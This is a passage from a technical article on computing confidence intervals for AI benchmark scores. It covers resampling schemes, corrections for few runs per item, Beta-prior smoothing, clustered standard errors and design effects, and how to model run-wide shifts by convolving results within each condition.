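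With two groups, a group bootstrap resample contains the lower-scoring group twice (probability 1/4), the higher-scoring group twice (1/4), or each group once (1/2). The exact 95% interval therefore runs from the lower group average to the higher one. It contains the true accuracy only if the two averages fall on opposite sides of that accuracy, which happens at most half the time for two independent draws.

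The Bayesian method that succeeded also used simulation. Bowyer and colleagues drew 10,000 combinations of overall accuracy and between-group variation from the prior, weighted each by how well it explained the data, and resampled them by weight. The resulting interval contains Monte Carlo error, but its coverage was much better than that of an interval computed exactly from the wrong model. As in the experiment with independent questions, the test favoured the Bayesian method because the simulated data came from the same distributions as the prior.

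Weighting draws from the prior can also become unreliable as data accumulate, because fewer of the draws fit the data. This may explain why Arawjo found that Bowyer and colleagues' related method for comparing two models on the same questions deteriorated beyond about 125 questions.

### Few runs per item

Adding items does not remove the plug-in error when an evaluator treats the items as fixed and resamples runs, because the evaluator must estimate each item's success rate separately, often from only three or five attempts.

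Let *p* be an item's true success rate and *p̂* the share of its *k* recorded attempts that succeeded. Run resampling gives an attempt at this item the variance *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) instead of *p*(1 − *p*). The average value of *p̂* is *p*, and the average value of *p̂*² is *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*. Subtracting one from the other shows that

average of *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) = *p*(1 − *p*) × (*k* − 1)/*k*.

With three runs, the estimated variance is a third too small on average. This holds for every item, so the benchmark's interval is too narrow by the same proportion with 5,000 items as with 50. Resampling questions also shrinks the estimated variance, but by a factor of (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is close enough to 1 on most benchmarks to ignore.

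Hesterberg points out that in stratified samples, where researchers sample each group separately, the shortfall in the bootstrap standard error depends on the sample size within each group, not on the total. In his example, a British survey of welfare cheating with two people sampled per group, the bootstrap standard error would be too small by a factor of √(1/2). A benchmark with two runs per item has the same structure, with items as the groups.

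The table shows the consequences for an interval around the average score of *k* runs, when there are enough items for the score to be approximately normally distributed.

| Runs (*k*) | Estimated variance ÷ true variance | Standard error too small by | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 29% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 18% | 89.0% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 11% | 92.0% |
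| 10 | 0.90 | 5% | 93.7% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 3% | 94.4% |

The remedy is to multiply the variance by *k*/(*k* − 1), or each deviation from the observed score by the square root of that factor. The study of soil-carbon questions applied this correction with 20 responses per item, where it makes little difference, but with three runs it widens the interval by 22%. Drawing *k* − 1 attempts per item instead of *k* gives the same variance, so convolving binomials with two trials each gives a corrected distribution for a three-run average.

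The correction is right for the total variance on average, but not for individual items. If a model solves an item three times out of three, the estimated variance is zero, and multiplying by 3/2 leaves it at zero. An item with a true success rate of 0.9 produces this result 73% of the time. For an item solved once or twice in three attempts, the corrected variance is 2/9 × 3/2 = 1/3, which is above the maximum possible variance of 1/4 for a right-or-wrong result. On average, these overestimates offset the variance missed on other items. But if the model passes every attempt at every item, there are no overestimates, and the corrected interval still has zero width.

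### Smoothing each item's success rate

A different remedy is to stop treating three successes out of three as certainty. With a flat Beta prior on each item's success rate, *s* successes in *k* attempts give a posterior average of

(*s* + 1)/(*k* + 2).

The evaluator can add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each item's results. With three runs, the possible success rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 become 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Every item then has some chance of success and some chance of failure, and the evaluator can convolve the new rates as before.

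Putting a flat prior on each item also shifts the score. Averaging the new rates over all items turns an observed score *a* into (*ka* + 1)/(*k* + 2), which for three runs is 0.6*a* + 0.2. A score of 90% becomes 74%, and adding more items does not reduce this bias. The prior adds two imaginary results per item, so with three runs, two out of every five results are imaginary. Bowyer and colleagues added only two imaginary results to the whole benchmark.

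The table uses an example benchmark of 100 items, of which a model always solves 70, never solves 20, and solves each of the other ten half of the time. The model's expected score is 75%. Three runs would produce mixed results on 7.5 items on average, and the table uses the average number of items with each result. The second row from the bottom uses a Beta prior whose two parameters match these counts, and the last row uses a method described below.

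| How the evaluator treats each item | Centre of the distribution | Standard deviation of the three-run average, in points |
|---|---|---|
| True success rates | 75% | 0.91 |
| Recorded shares | 75% | 0.75 |
| Recorded shares, variance × 3/2 | 75% | 0.91 |
| Flat prior | 65% | 2.35 |
| Prior fitted across items, about Beta(0.12, 0.04) | 75% | 1.05 |
| Flat prior, rescaled to the observed score | 75% | 2.77 |

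The flat prior adds back far too much spread here because it treats 90 perfectly predictable items as uncertain. Its 95% interval, about 60% to 70%, still excludes the true value.

A fitted prior uses results from the other items to estimate how common such predictable items are. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) uses one to predict the chance that a language model solves a mathematics problem at least once in many attempts. For each model, it chooses the parameters *a* and *b* of a Beta distribution that make the recorded successes on all 57 problems most likely. The posterior for a problem with *s* successes in *k* attempts is then Beta(*a* + *s*, *b* + *k* − *s*), with mean (*a* + *s*)/(*a* + *b* + *k*).

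If the fitted prior has the same average as the observed scores, smoothing does not change the overall score. In the 100-item example, most of the fitted distribution lies close to 0 or 1, so an item with three successes out of three gets an estimate of 0.988 instead of 0.8. The estimated standard deviation is 1.05 points, slightly above the true value of 0.91.

A Beta distribution may still fit the items poorly, for example when a model can't solve a distinct group of tasks at all. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) also fits a Beta prior across tasks, with an optional zero-inflated version that handles this case by giving some tasks a success rate of zero. The evaluator must also treat the items as members of one population when estimating their success rates, even if the interval is meant only for those items.

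### The Bayesian method of *Don't Pass@k*

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) applies a flat Beta prior to each item and derives a closed formula for the uncertainty, so its method needs neither resampling nor convolution. To allow partial credit, it sorts answers into several categories, replaces the Beta prior with a Dirichlet prior, its equivalent for more than two outcomes, and lets the evaluator weight each category.

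In the right-or-wrong case, the posterior average of the score is the shrunken value (*ka* + 1)/(*k* + 2), and its variance is

(1/*N*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ + 1)(*k* − *s*ᵢ + 1) / [(*k* + 2)²(*k* + 3)],

where *s*ᵢ is the number of successes on item *i*. When the items are numerous, the posterior is close to normal, so these two quantities are enough for an interval. It describes the expected score on the given items and says nothing about new ones.

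Hariri and colleagues recognise that the posterior average differs from the ordinary score. Every model's score shrinks by the same rule, so the ranking doesn't change. They multiply the standard deviation by (*k* + 2)/*k* to return to the ordinary scale.

With few runs, this rescaled value is too large as a standard error for the observed average. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the flat prior assumes, the average posterior variance for one item is 1/(6(*k* + 2)). Rescaling turns this into (*k* + 2)/(6*k*²), but the true variance of an item's recorded average is 1/(6*k*). The rescaled variance is therefore too large by a factor of (*k* + 2)/*k*, which makes an interval from three runs 29% too wide. In the 100-item example, where most items are predictable, the rescaled standard deviation is about three times the true one. Hariri and colleagues ran each model up to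 80 times on sets of competition mathematics problems, and with 80 runs the factor is only 1.025.

A prior can also be built from earlier results, such as those of an older version of the same model. The evaluator adds the older model's attempts at each question to the new model's attempts as if they were extra data. In a simulation with eight artificial models and 30 questions, adding up to four old attempts per question improved the ranking when the new models had only a few runs. With eight or sixteen old attempts, the prior eventually made the ranking worse than a flat prior would have, because it outweighed the new results.

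### A Student-t interval from three runs

A variance estimated from few runs is also uncertain. Multiplying the estimate by *k*/(*k* − 1) removes its bias but not this uncertainty.

*Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by combining variance estimates from many tasks. In its benchmark, one AI agent writes a software library, and other agents try to write programs with it. The first agent attempts each of 15 library tasks three times, and each attempt is scored on how correct and how simple the resulting programs are.

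For each task, Orlanski and colleagues compute the variance of the three scores around that task's own average, dividing by *k* − 1. This has the *k*/(*k* − 1) correction built in. If *s*ᵢ² is the variance for task *i* and there are *N* tasks, the standard error of the benchmark score is

(1/*N*) × √(Σ *s*ᵢ²/*k*).

They replace 1.96 with a multiplier from Student's *t* distribution. The multiplier depends on the degrees of freedom, which measure how much information the variance estimate contains. The Welch–Satterthwaite formula calculates the degrees of freedom from the task variances. If all 15 tasks vary equally, each contributes two degrees of freedom, and the total of 30 gives a multiplier of 2.04. If a single task causes nearly all the variation, the total is close to 2 and the multiplier approaches 4.30, the value for a single set of three scores.

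Libraries designed by Claude Fable 5.1 score 47.5 on the benchmark, with an interval from 46.4 to 48.5. Orlanski and colleagues point out that three runs per task are too few to guarantee 95% coverage, since the method also assumes that repeated scores on a task are roughly normal. Like run resampling, the method assigns a task zero variance if its three scores are equal. The interval accounts only for variation from rerunning the same 15 tasks.

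### Choosing the wrong resampling scheme

Even with plenty of items, an exactly computed interval can have the wrong coverage if the resampling scheme doesn't match the score. Engineers at Indeed compared five schemes for estimating an interval for a model's average accuracy on new inputs of the same kind. They simulated a model that sorts inputs into four categories with a true accuracy of 70%, generated 2,000 sets of results for each setting, and drew 5,000 resamples from each set.

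With one run on 200 items, the intervals from ordinary question resampling covered the true accuracy 96.0% of the time and averaged 12.7 points wide. Three other schemes used five runs per item and centred their intervals on the average of all 1,000 results. Their performance depends on the variance between items, which is *b* = 0.0053 in this simulation, and the variance between attempts on the same item, which is *w* = 0.2047. The average over five runs therefore has a true variance of (*b* + *w*/5)/200.

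| What the evaluator redraws | Bootstrap variance × 200 | Predicted coverage | Simulated coverage | Simulated width, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items, with all five results | *b* + *w*/5 = 0.046 | 95.0% | 95.2% | 5.9 |
| Items, then five attempts at each | *b* + *w*/5 + 0.8 × *w*/5 = 0.079 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 7.8 |
| Items, then one attempt at each | *b* + *w* = 0.210 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 12.7 |

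When the bootstrap keeps all of each item's results, its variance matches the true variance. Redrawing the attempts adds their noise again, multiplied by (*k* − 1)/*k* = 0.8, which widens the interval by about 30%. With a single redrawn attempt, the bootstrap simulates a one-run score, which is far noisier than the five-run average the evaluator reports. The predictions come from the exact variances and agree with the simulation, so convolution would have given almost the same three coverages.

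The fifth scheme replaces the five answers to each item with the most common one. With five runs, its interval never contained the true accuracy, because a majority vote is more accurate than a single answer. In a simpler case with two possible answers and a 70% success rate on every item, a vote among three attempts is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. The width of Indeed's interval with five runs implies that the voting system was right about 88% of the time. An interval around 88% would be appropriate for a product that takes a vote, but not for one that gives a single answer.

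The differences in coverage are large because Indeed's items hardly differ in difficulty. Only 2.5% of total variance lies between items, compared with about 75% in the median case of the programming problems that Zhou and colleagues studied. With a 75% share and five runs, the coverage predicted from the variances is 95.5% when the evaluator redraws both items and attempts, and 97.2% with a single redrawn attempt.

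The extra variance can help when there are few items. Anglin simulated texts by different people, which have the same structure as repeated attempts at different items. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, redrawing whole people gave 91.7% coverage, while also redrawing texts within each person gave 94.7%. Both versions included an imaginary person with one success and one failure. In theory, redrawing the texts adds too much variance, but here it offset the bootstrap's tendency to give intervals that are too narrow for small samples. With only about three texts per person, it made the intervals too wide.

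### A formula or a bootstrap?

Indeed's simulation also included a normal approximation, which divides the standard deviation of the item averages by √*N*. For 200 items and five runs, its intervals covered the true accuracy 94.7% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the bootstrap that redraws items with all their results. Its intervals averaged 5.94 points wide, and the bootstrap's averaged 5.92. With 2,000 repetitions, each coverage figure has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so the two methods performed about equally well.

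Miller would expect this tie, because the average of many independent scores is approximately normal by the central limit theorem. He considers bootstrapping unnecessary "unless a complicated sampling scheme or estimator is being used".

Indeed's engineers partly agree, but reply that a method can be unnecessary without being inappropriate. They recommend both methods, or the bootstrap if an evaluator wants a single method for many kinds of measurement. In their experience, Miller's exceptions are common. Average cost and response time can have very skewed distributions, and some measures have no convenient formula for the standard error. Evaluators may also have to derive a new formula when they change how they collect data, such as by moving from one run per item to several.

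A formula can also give the wrong interval when someone applies it to the wrong kind of score. Miller found that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the formula for right-or-wrong scores to compute all its standard errors, including those for fractional scores. For fractional scores, that formula tends to give intervals that are too wide.

Even an exactly computed bootstrap has little advantage over the formula for plain accuracy, because the two give nearly the same interval on large benchmarks and fail in the same way on small ones.

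Indeed's argument is stronger for other measures. Its engineers repeated the simulation with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. For a single run, a published formula matched the bootstrap almost exactly, but they knew of no simple way to extend it to several runs. The bootstrap needed no new derivation, and its intervals covered the true value 94.3% of the time with 200 items and five runs. Because kappa is not an average of item scores, convolving the items' results does not give its distribution directly.

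## Which correlations leave the exact computation intact?

Convolution can give the wrong answer when results are correlated. The objection that items are "correlated across model runs" could mean any of three things: repeated attempts at an item agree because the item is easy or hard, related questions succeed or fail together, or a whole run goes well or badly. Differences in difficulty don't interfere with the calculation, related questions need only one change to it, and a run-wide shift needs a different approach.

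### Three kinds of agreement

In each of the next three tables, a model attempts four items four times and succeeds in eight of the sixteen attempts. Here, attempts at the same item mostly agree:

| Item | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| K | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| L | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Items solved | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A success on item K in one run makes a success on K in another run look more likely only because it suggests that K is easy. Once the evaluator has given K its own success rate of 0.75, the result of one attempt at K doesn't help predict the next. It doesn't help predict results on item L even before K's rate is known. The items are independent, so convolving them one at a time is correct. Their success rates match those of items A to D in the first example, and the variance of the total is 0.375.

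In the next table, items J and K ask about one passage of text, and L and M ask about another:

| Item | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| K | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| L | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| M | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Items solved | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Every item has a recorded success rate of 0.5, and the model always solves either both questions about a passage or neither. If the two passages are independent, the total is 0, 2 or 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, which gives a variance of 2. Convolving the four items as if they were independent would instead give Binomial(4, 0.5), with a variance of 1.

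In the last table, all four items rise and fall together:

| Item | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| K | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| L | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| M | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Items solved | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

In the next run, the model now solves either all of the items or none, and the variance is 4. Convolving the items separately would again give a variance of 1, and there are no independent groups of items left to convolve.

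### Convolving independent groups

The calculation requires independence only between the quantities it convolves. If the results fall into *G* mutually independent groups, the evaluator can work out the distribution of each group's total, accounting for any correlation within the group, and then convolve the *G* distributions.

For a pair of questions, let *p* and *q* be the two success rates and *r* the probability that the model solves both. The pair's total is then

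- 0 with probability 1 − *p* − *q* + *r*,
- 1 with probability *p* + *q* − 2*r*,
- 2 with probability *r*.

If the questions are independent, *r* = *pq*, and ordinary convolution gives these same probabilities. In the table with two passages, *r* is 0.5 instead of 0.25, so the pair's total is 0 or 2 with equal probability. Grouping adds almost no computation, because the overall total still lies between 0 and *N*.

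For repeated attempts, the group is an item's whole row. Question resampling with recorded averages already follows this rule because it draws complete rows. *2d-fet-bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can lay out transistors on irregular flakes of material, resamples this way for 128 tasks with five attempts each. GPT5.6-Luna succeeded in 399 of its 640 attempts. It passed all five attempts on 56 tasks, none on 25, and between one and four on the other 47. Keeping each task's attempts together gives a standard error between 3.4 and 3.7 percentage points, depending on the exact counts for those 47 tasks, compared with 1.9 if the 640 attempts are treated as independent.

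### Five passages with two questions each

For related questions, the evaluator resamples whole clusters. Suppose a model answers two questions about each of five passages, once each, and gets these results:

| Passage | Question 1 | Question 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To imitate a new benchmark with new passages, the evaluator draws five passages with replacement and keeps both answers each time. One draw contributes 0, 1 or 2 correct answers with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The polynomial for the total is therefore (0.4 + 0.2*u* + 0.4*u*²)⁵, which equals

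(32 + 80*u* + 240*u*² + 360*u*³ + 570*u*⁴ + 561*u*⁵ + 570*u*⁶ + … + 32*u*¹⁰)/3,125.

The omitted terms mirror the earlier ones. Ignoring the passages and drawing ten separate questions would give Binomial(10, 0.5).

| | Ten separate questions | Five whole passages |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the number correct | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Standard error of the score | 15.8 points | 20.0 points |
| Probability of at most two correct | 0.055 | 0.113 |
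| Exact 95% percentile interval | 20% to 80% | 10% to 90% |

The variance grows by a factor of 1.6. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives Leslie Kish's formula for it,

design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of questions per cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between two results in the same cluster. In the example, the model solves both questions about a passage with probability 0.4, compared with 0.25 under independence. Dividing the difference of 0.15 by the variance of a single result, 0.25, gives *ρ* = 0.6. A benchmark with 100 such passages and 200 questions would have a standard error of 4.5 points instead of 3.5, the same as 125 unrelated questions.

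If the error bar should cover new passages, the evaluator needs to group questions by passage, because a hard passage lowers the score on all its questions. If the passages are fixed, their difficulty is already part of each question's success rate. Attempts are then usually independent when the model answers each question in a separate conversation, and the evaluator can convolve the questions one by one. If the model answers a passage's questions in a single conversation, one misreading can spoil several answers, so the evaluator should draw all the results for that passage from the same recorded run.

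### Miller's clustered standard errors

Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks with results from Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension with several questions per passage, and MGSM has 250 school-level maths problems, each in ten languages. The last column below shows the *ρ* that Kish's formula implies if all clusters in a benchmark are the same size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Questions per cluster | Standard error, unclustered | Standard error, clustered | Ratio | Implied *ρ* |
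|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 16.4 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 3.3 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 10.0 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.28 |

A 95% interval for DROP therefore extends about 2.6 points on either side of the score, rather than 0.9. DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its clustered standard error is more than twice as large. After correcting for clustering, the effective number of independent questions is about 1,000 for DROP, about 2,900 for RACE-H and about 700 for MGSM.

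Cluster size and within-cluster correlation both contribute to the difference. The ratio would be about 1.5 if DROP kept its 16 questions per passage but had RACE-H's weak correlation, or if it kept its correlation but had RACE-H's smaller clusters. The implied correlation for DROP is probably somewhat too high, since passages with unusually many questions increase the design effect beyond what the average cluster size suggests.

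Grouping hardly matters when clusters are very small. *Accuracy and Cost Claims Do Not Survive Re-Execution in Agentic VideoQA* (2026) used 1,283 questions about 922 videos, an average of 1.39 per video. Resampling whole videos changed the intervals only slightly. By Kish's formula, even a correlation of 0.5 would widen them by about 9% at that average size.

The description of *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, cites Miller and attributes the threefold increase for DROP to repeated sampling of the same item, but Miller's table concerns groups of related but different questions. His formula can also handle repeated attempts if each item is treated as a cluster, though the size of the correction would then depend on how consistently the model answers each item.

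Miller's formula for the clustered variance sums the deviations from the overall score within each cluster, squares each sum, adds the squares and divides by *N*². In the five-passage example, the sums are 1, 1, 0, −1 and −1, so the variance is 4/100 and the standard error is 20 points. When all clusters have the same size, the version derived in his appendix matches the variance of the exact cluster bootstrap. Convolution also gives the shape of the distribution, which matters mainly when there are few clusters.

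### Clusters of unequal size

If clusters differ in size, resamples can contain different numbers of questions. *2d-fet-bench* groups related tasks in some of its analyses and handles this by dividing the total of the drawn outcomes by the number of drawn tasks. Both are random, so the distribution of the number of correct answers isn't enough to determine the distribution of the score.

Suppose a benchmark has two passages. The first has one question, which the model answers correctly, and the second has three, of which it answers one correctly. The score is 2/4, or 50%. The evaluator draws two passages with replacement:

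| Passages drawn | Probability | Correct answers | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First twice | 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| One of each | 0.50 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Second twice | 0.25 | 2 | 6 | 33% |

The number of correct answers is always two, and all the variation comes from the number of questions. The evaluator therefore needs the joint distribution of the two counts. In polynomial form, a cluster with *c* correct answers out of *n* questions contributes *u*^*c* *v*^*n*, where *v* counts questions in the same way that *u* counts successes. Averaging these terms over the *G* clusters and raising the result to the power *G* gives the joint distribution. Here,

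(½*uv* + ½*uv*³)² = ¼*u*²*v*² + ½*u*²*v*⁴ + ¼*u*²*v*⁶.

The resampled scores average 58.3%, not 50%, because small clusters have more influence on the score in resamples with few questions. The standard deviation of the resampled scores is 25 points, but Miller's formula gives 17.7 because it treats the denominator as fixed. Both discrepancies shrink as the number of clusters grows, as long as no single cluster dominates.

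A two-dimensional array can become large. In one of its groupings, *2d-fet-bench* has 61 clusters, the largest with 31 tasks. A resample could contain up to 1,891 tasks and 9,455 successes, so the full array would have about 18 million entries. But the evaluator can find the probability that the score is at most some value *a* with a one-dimensional convolution, because

(total correct)/(total questions) ≤ *a* exactly when Σ(*c* − *an*) ≤ 0.

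Each draw contributes a single number, *c* − *an*. For *a* = 62%, these numbers are multiples of 0.02 if successes are counted in fifths of a task, so an array of about 95,000 entries is enough. Repeating the calculation for different values of *a* locates the ends of the interval.

Another option is to give every cluster the same weight. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), which tests whether models can find gaps in descriptions of research ideas, resamples whole repositories or papers and also reports a version that weights these sources equally within each class of input. For a plain average, equal weights fix the denominator, so ordinary convolution works again if the cluster averages fit on a common grid. Equal weights also change the target from performance on a typical question to performance on a typical passage. In the two-passage example, the equally weighted score is (100% + 33%)/2, or 67%.

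### When there are few clusters

Adding more questions about the same sources does little to reduce the uncertainty from the choice of sources. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, studied a system that answers questions by querying databases. One of their two benchmarks has 1,534 questions but only 11 databases, or about 139 questions per database. A correlation of 0.02 between questions about the same database would multiply the variance by almost four. Venkat and Anjali resample whole databases and call the resulting intervals approximate.

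A larger correlation can overturn a conclusion. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) compared two systems on 80 database tasks generated from 10 families of templates. Resampling individual tasks gave an interval of 11.2 to 37.5 percentage points for the difference in their success rates. Resampling whole families gave an interval of −12.5 to 56.2 points. This is 2.6 times as wide, which matches Kish's formula for families of eight tasks with a correlation of about 0.8. The paper treats the direction of the difference as supported but its size as poorly determined, and warns that a bootstrap over 10 clusters is unreliable.

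Exact convolution wouldn't remove that unreliability. With *G* equal-sized clusters, the bootstrap variance is too small by a factor of (*G* − 1)/*G*, and the spread of 10 cluster totals is an imprecise estimate of the true spread. If the totals are roughly normal, correcting for both problems makes a 10-cluster interval about 22% wider. *GYROval* cites the econometricians Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller for a rough minimum of 50 clusters, and reports that tests at the 5% level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time with 11 to 20 clusters. This fits the low coverage that Bowyer and colleagues found with few groups.

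Tasks that share a source aren't always correlated, however. *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 84 game-development tasks built on 11 shared game files. Success rates, averaged over the models, had a correlation of about zero between tasks in the same file. Clustering by file increased the standard errors by only 6% on average and changed no conclusion about the ranking. The correlation estimate is uncertain with 11 files, but there is no sign of an effect like DROP's.

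Grouping can even make results look more certain. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, analysed the ranking of 173 systems on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from only 12 code repositories. They compared three ways of redrawing the tasks:

| What varies | Systems in the leading tier |
|---|---|
| Tasks, drawn from the whole benchmark | 13 |
| Tasks, drawn separately within each repository | 12 |
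| Whole repositories | 4 |

A tier is a group of systems whose plausible ranks overlap. Drawing tasks within each repository simulates new issues from the same 12 projects. This scheme fits the convolution rule because the repositories are independent groups, each with a fixed number of tasks. The third scheme multiplies each repository's total deviation by a random factor shared by all its tasks and all systems. The smaller tier could mean that differences between systems partly cancel within repositories, but a spread estimated from 12 repositories could also be too small by chance. Xu and colleagues treat the result only as a stress test.

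On a customer-service benchmark with 114 tasks in three categories, the same method reduced the leading system's probability of ranking first from 94.3% to 75.5%. Each category's random factor has six equally likely values, so a program could list all 6³ = 216 combinations. But three categories would still be too few to show how results vary between categories.

### When the clusters are unknown

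Evaluators can't always tell which items belong in the same cluster. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends clustering on the unit of randomization, such as a passage of text. This works when a benchmark's developers first chose passages and then wrote questions about them. Many benchmarks weren't built in such a clear order, and two tasks can share a data file, a template or a code library without any label showing it.

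Basedash, a company that makes data-analysis software, found that a model could fail four questions on the company's internal benchmark by misreading one table. Its engineers now put two questions in the same cluster if they share such data or are variants of each other. If question 1 shares data with question 2, and question 2 is a variant of question 3, all three go in one cluster.

This linking can produce very large clusters. In *2d-fet-bench*, tasks can share a written specification, a source image or both. Grouping by specification gives 104 clusters and grouping by image gives 82. Linking tasks that share either one gives 61, and the largest contains almost a quarter of all tasks. Even these 61 clusters may not be independent, because images with different labels might show the same physical flake. *2d-fet-bench* therefore repeats a main comparison with each grouping, and the corrected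 interval includes zero every time.

Convolution is justified only between groups whose scores are independent of each other. A shared specification makes the scores of a few tasks dependent, but a server fault or a change of prompt format can affect every item in a run, so that all the items belong to one group.

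## Can the distribution be computed exactly when a whole run shifts all items together?

An evaluator can still compute the score's distribution exactly when a shared condition raises or lowers the results of a whole run. The evaluator can either model this run-wide shift or keep each run's results together. Measuring the shift is harder, because a few runs provide very little information about it.

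### Why redrawing items separately fails

Run resampling draws an attempt for each item separately, so a resampled run might combine item 1 from a good run with item 2 from a bad one. Across many items, the good and bad results largely cancel out, which can't happen in a real run because all the items share the same condition.

In the last of the earlier tables with items J to M, the model solved either all four items or none in every run. Drawing the items separately gives Binomial(4, 0.5), under which such a run has a probability of only 1/8. Convolving the items one by one gives this wrong distribution directly, and a Monte Carlo bootstrap that redraws attempts item by item converges to it. Recording more runs doesn't correct the error, because separate draws discard which items succeeded together.

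Resampling questions does not capture the shift either. If the recorded runs happened under favourable conditions, every item's average is too high, which moves the centre of the interval but hardly changes its width.

### A hundred items and a shift of four points

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, and the model solves each one half the time on average. Half of all runs happen under good conditions, which raise every item's success rate to 54%, and the other half happen under bad conditions, which lower it to 46%. Within a run, the items are independent.

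In both good and bad runs, the number of successes has a variance of 100 × 0.54 × 0.46 = 24.84. The expected number is 54 in a good run and 46 in a bad one, which adds 4² = 16 to the variance. The total is 40.84, compared with 25 for independent items, so the standard deviation of the score rises from 5 to 6.39 percentage points.

The correlation between any two items is tiny. Their covariance is 0.04² = 0.0016, and dividing this by the variance of one result, 0.25, gives a correlation of 0.0064. But there are 9,900 ordered pairs of items, and together they contribute 9,900 × 0.0016 = 15.84 to the variance. For *N* items with the same success rate *p* and the same correlation *ρ* between every pair, the variance of the total is

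*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

This is Kish's design effect with the whole benchmark as one cluster. Here it gives 25 × (1 + 99 × 0.0064) = 40.84. The effect grows with the number of items because adding items averages out their independent noise but not the shift.

| Items | Standard deviation if independent, in points | With the shift, in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
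| 500 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| no limit | 0 | 4.0 | – |

A shift too small to notice on a short benchmark can therefore dominate the run-to-run variation on a long one. The shift doubles the variance of the score when its standard deviation roughly equals the standard error calculated by assuming independent items. For 500 items with 50% success rates, that standard error is 2.2 percentage points.

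### Convolving within each condition

In this example, the items are independent once the run's condition is known. The evaluator can convolve them separately under each condition and then average the resulting distributions. If condition *c* occurs with probability *π*(*c*), then

P(total = *t*) = Σ *π*(*c*) × P(total = *t*, given condition *c*).

For the 100 items, the distribution is an equal mixture of Binomial(100, 0.46) and Binomial(100, 0.54). Its 95% percentile interval for a single run is 38 to 62 successes. Convolution without the shift gives 40 to 60, which contains only about 90% of new runs. The shift raises the probability of at least 65 successes from 0.0018 to about 0.009.

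The evaluator must convolve before averaging. Averaging each item's two success rates first gives 0.5 for every item, and convolving those rates gives Binomial(100, 0.5) again.

The items can have different success rates, and the condition can affect them differently. One simple model multiplies every item's odds of success by the same factor. A factor of 1.17 raises a 50% success rate to 54%, but a 90% rate only to 91.4%. The rate doesn't change for items that the model always or never solves. A benchmark's score therefore shifts less if few of its items are of middling difficulty.

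Banks use the same calculation for losses on loans, since many borrowers can default together in a recession. Andersen and Sidenius (2004), in *Extensions to the Gaussian Copula*, describe a method that Andersen had published with Sidenius and Basu a year earlier. Let *Z* be the state of the economy, *p*ₙ(*Z*) the chance that borrower *n* defaults in that state, and *k*ₙ the resulting loss in whole units. Given *Z*, defaults are independent, so the distribution of the total loss *L*ₙ on the first *n* borrowers follows the recursion

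P(*L*ₙ₊₁ = *K*) = *p*ₙ₊₁(*Z*) × P(*L*ₙ = *K* − *k*ₙ₊₁) + (1 − *p*ₙ₊₁(*Z*)) × P(*L*ₙ = *K*).

If each loss is one unit, this is the Lord–Wingersky recursion with borrowers in place of test items. The bank repeats it for many values of *Z* and averages the results. Andersen and Sidenius describe the recursion as a form of discrete convolution and report that it was faster than Fourier methods for their standard model. The open-source finance library QuantLib implements it in *recursivelossmodel.hpp* for borrowers with different default rates and loan sizes.

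In the standard model, a borrower defaults when a weighted sum of *Z* and the borrower's own luck falls below a threshold. Both are standard normal variables, with weights *a* and √(1 − *a*²). An evaluator can use the same model for items. With a weight of about 0.1, the shared condition *Z* accounts for only about 1% of the variance of the weighted sum, but at a success rate of 50%, one standard deviation of *Z* changes that rate by about 4 points. Because *Z* is continuous, the program has to approximate the average over *Z* with a finite number of values, which adds a small, non-random error. Using 50 values for 100 items takes about 260,000 updates.

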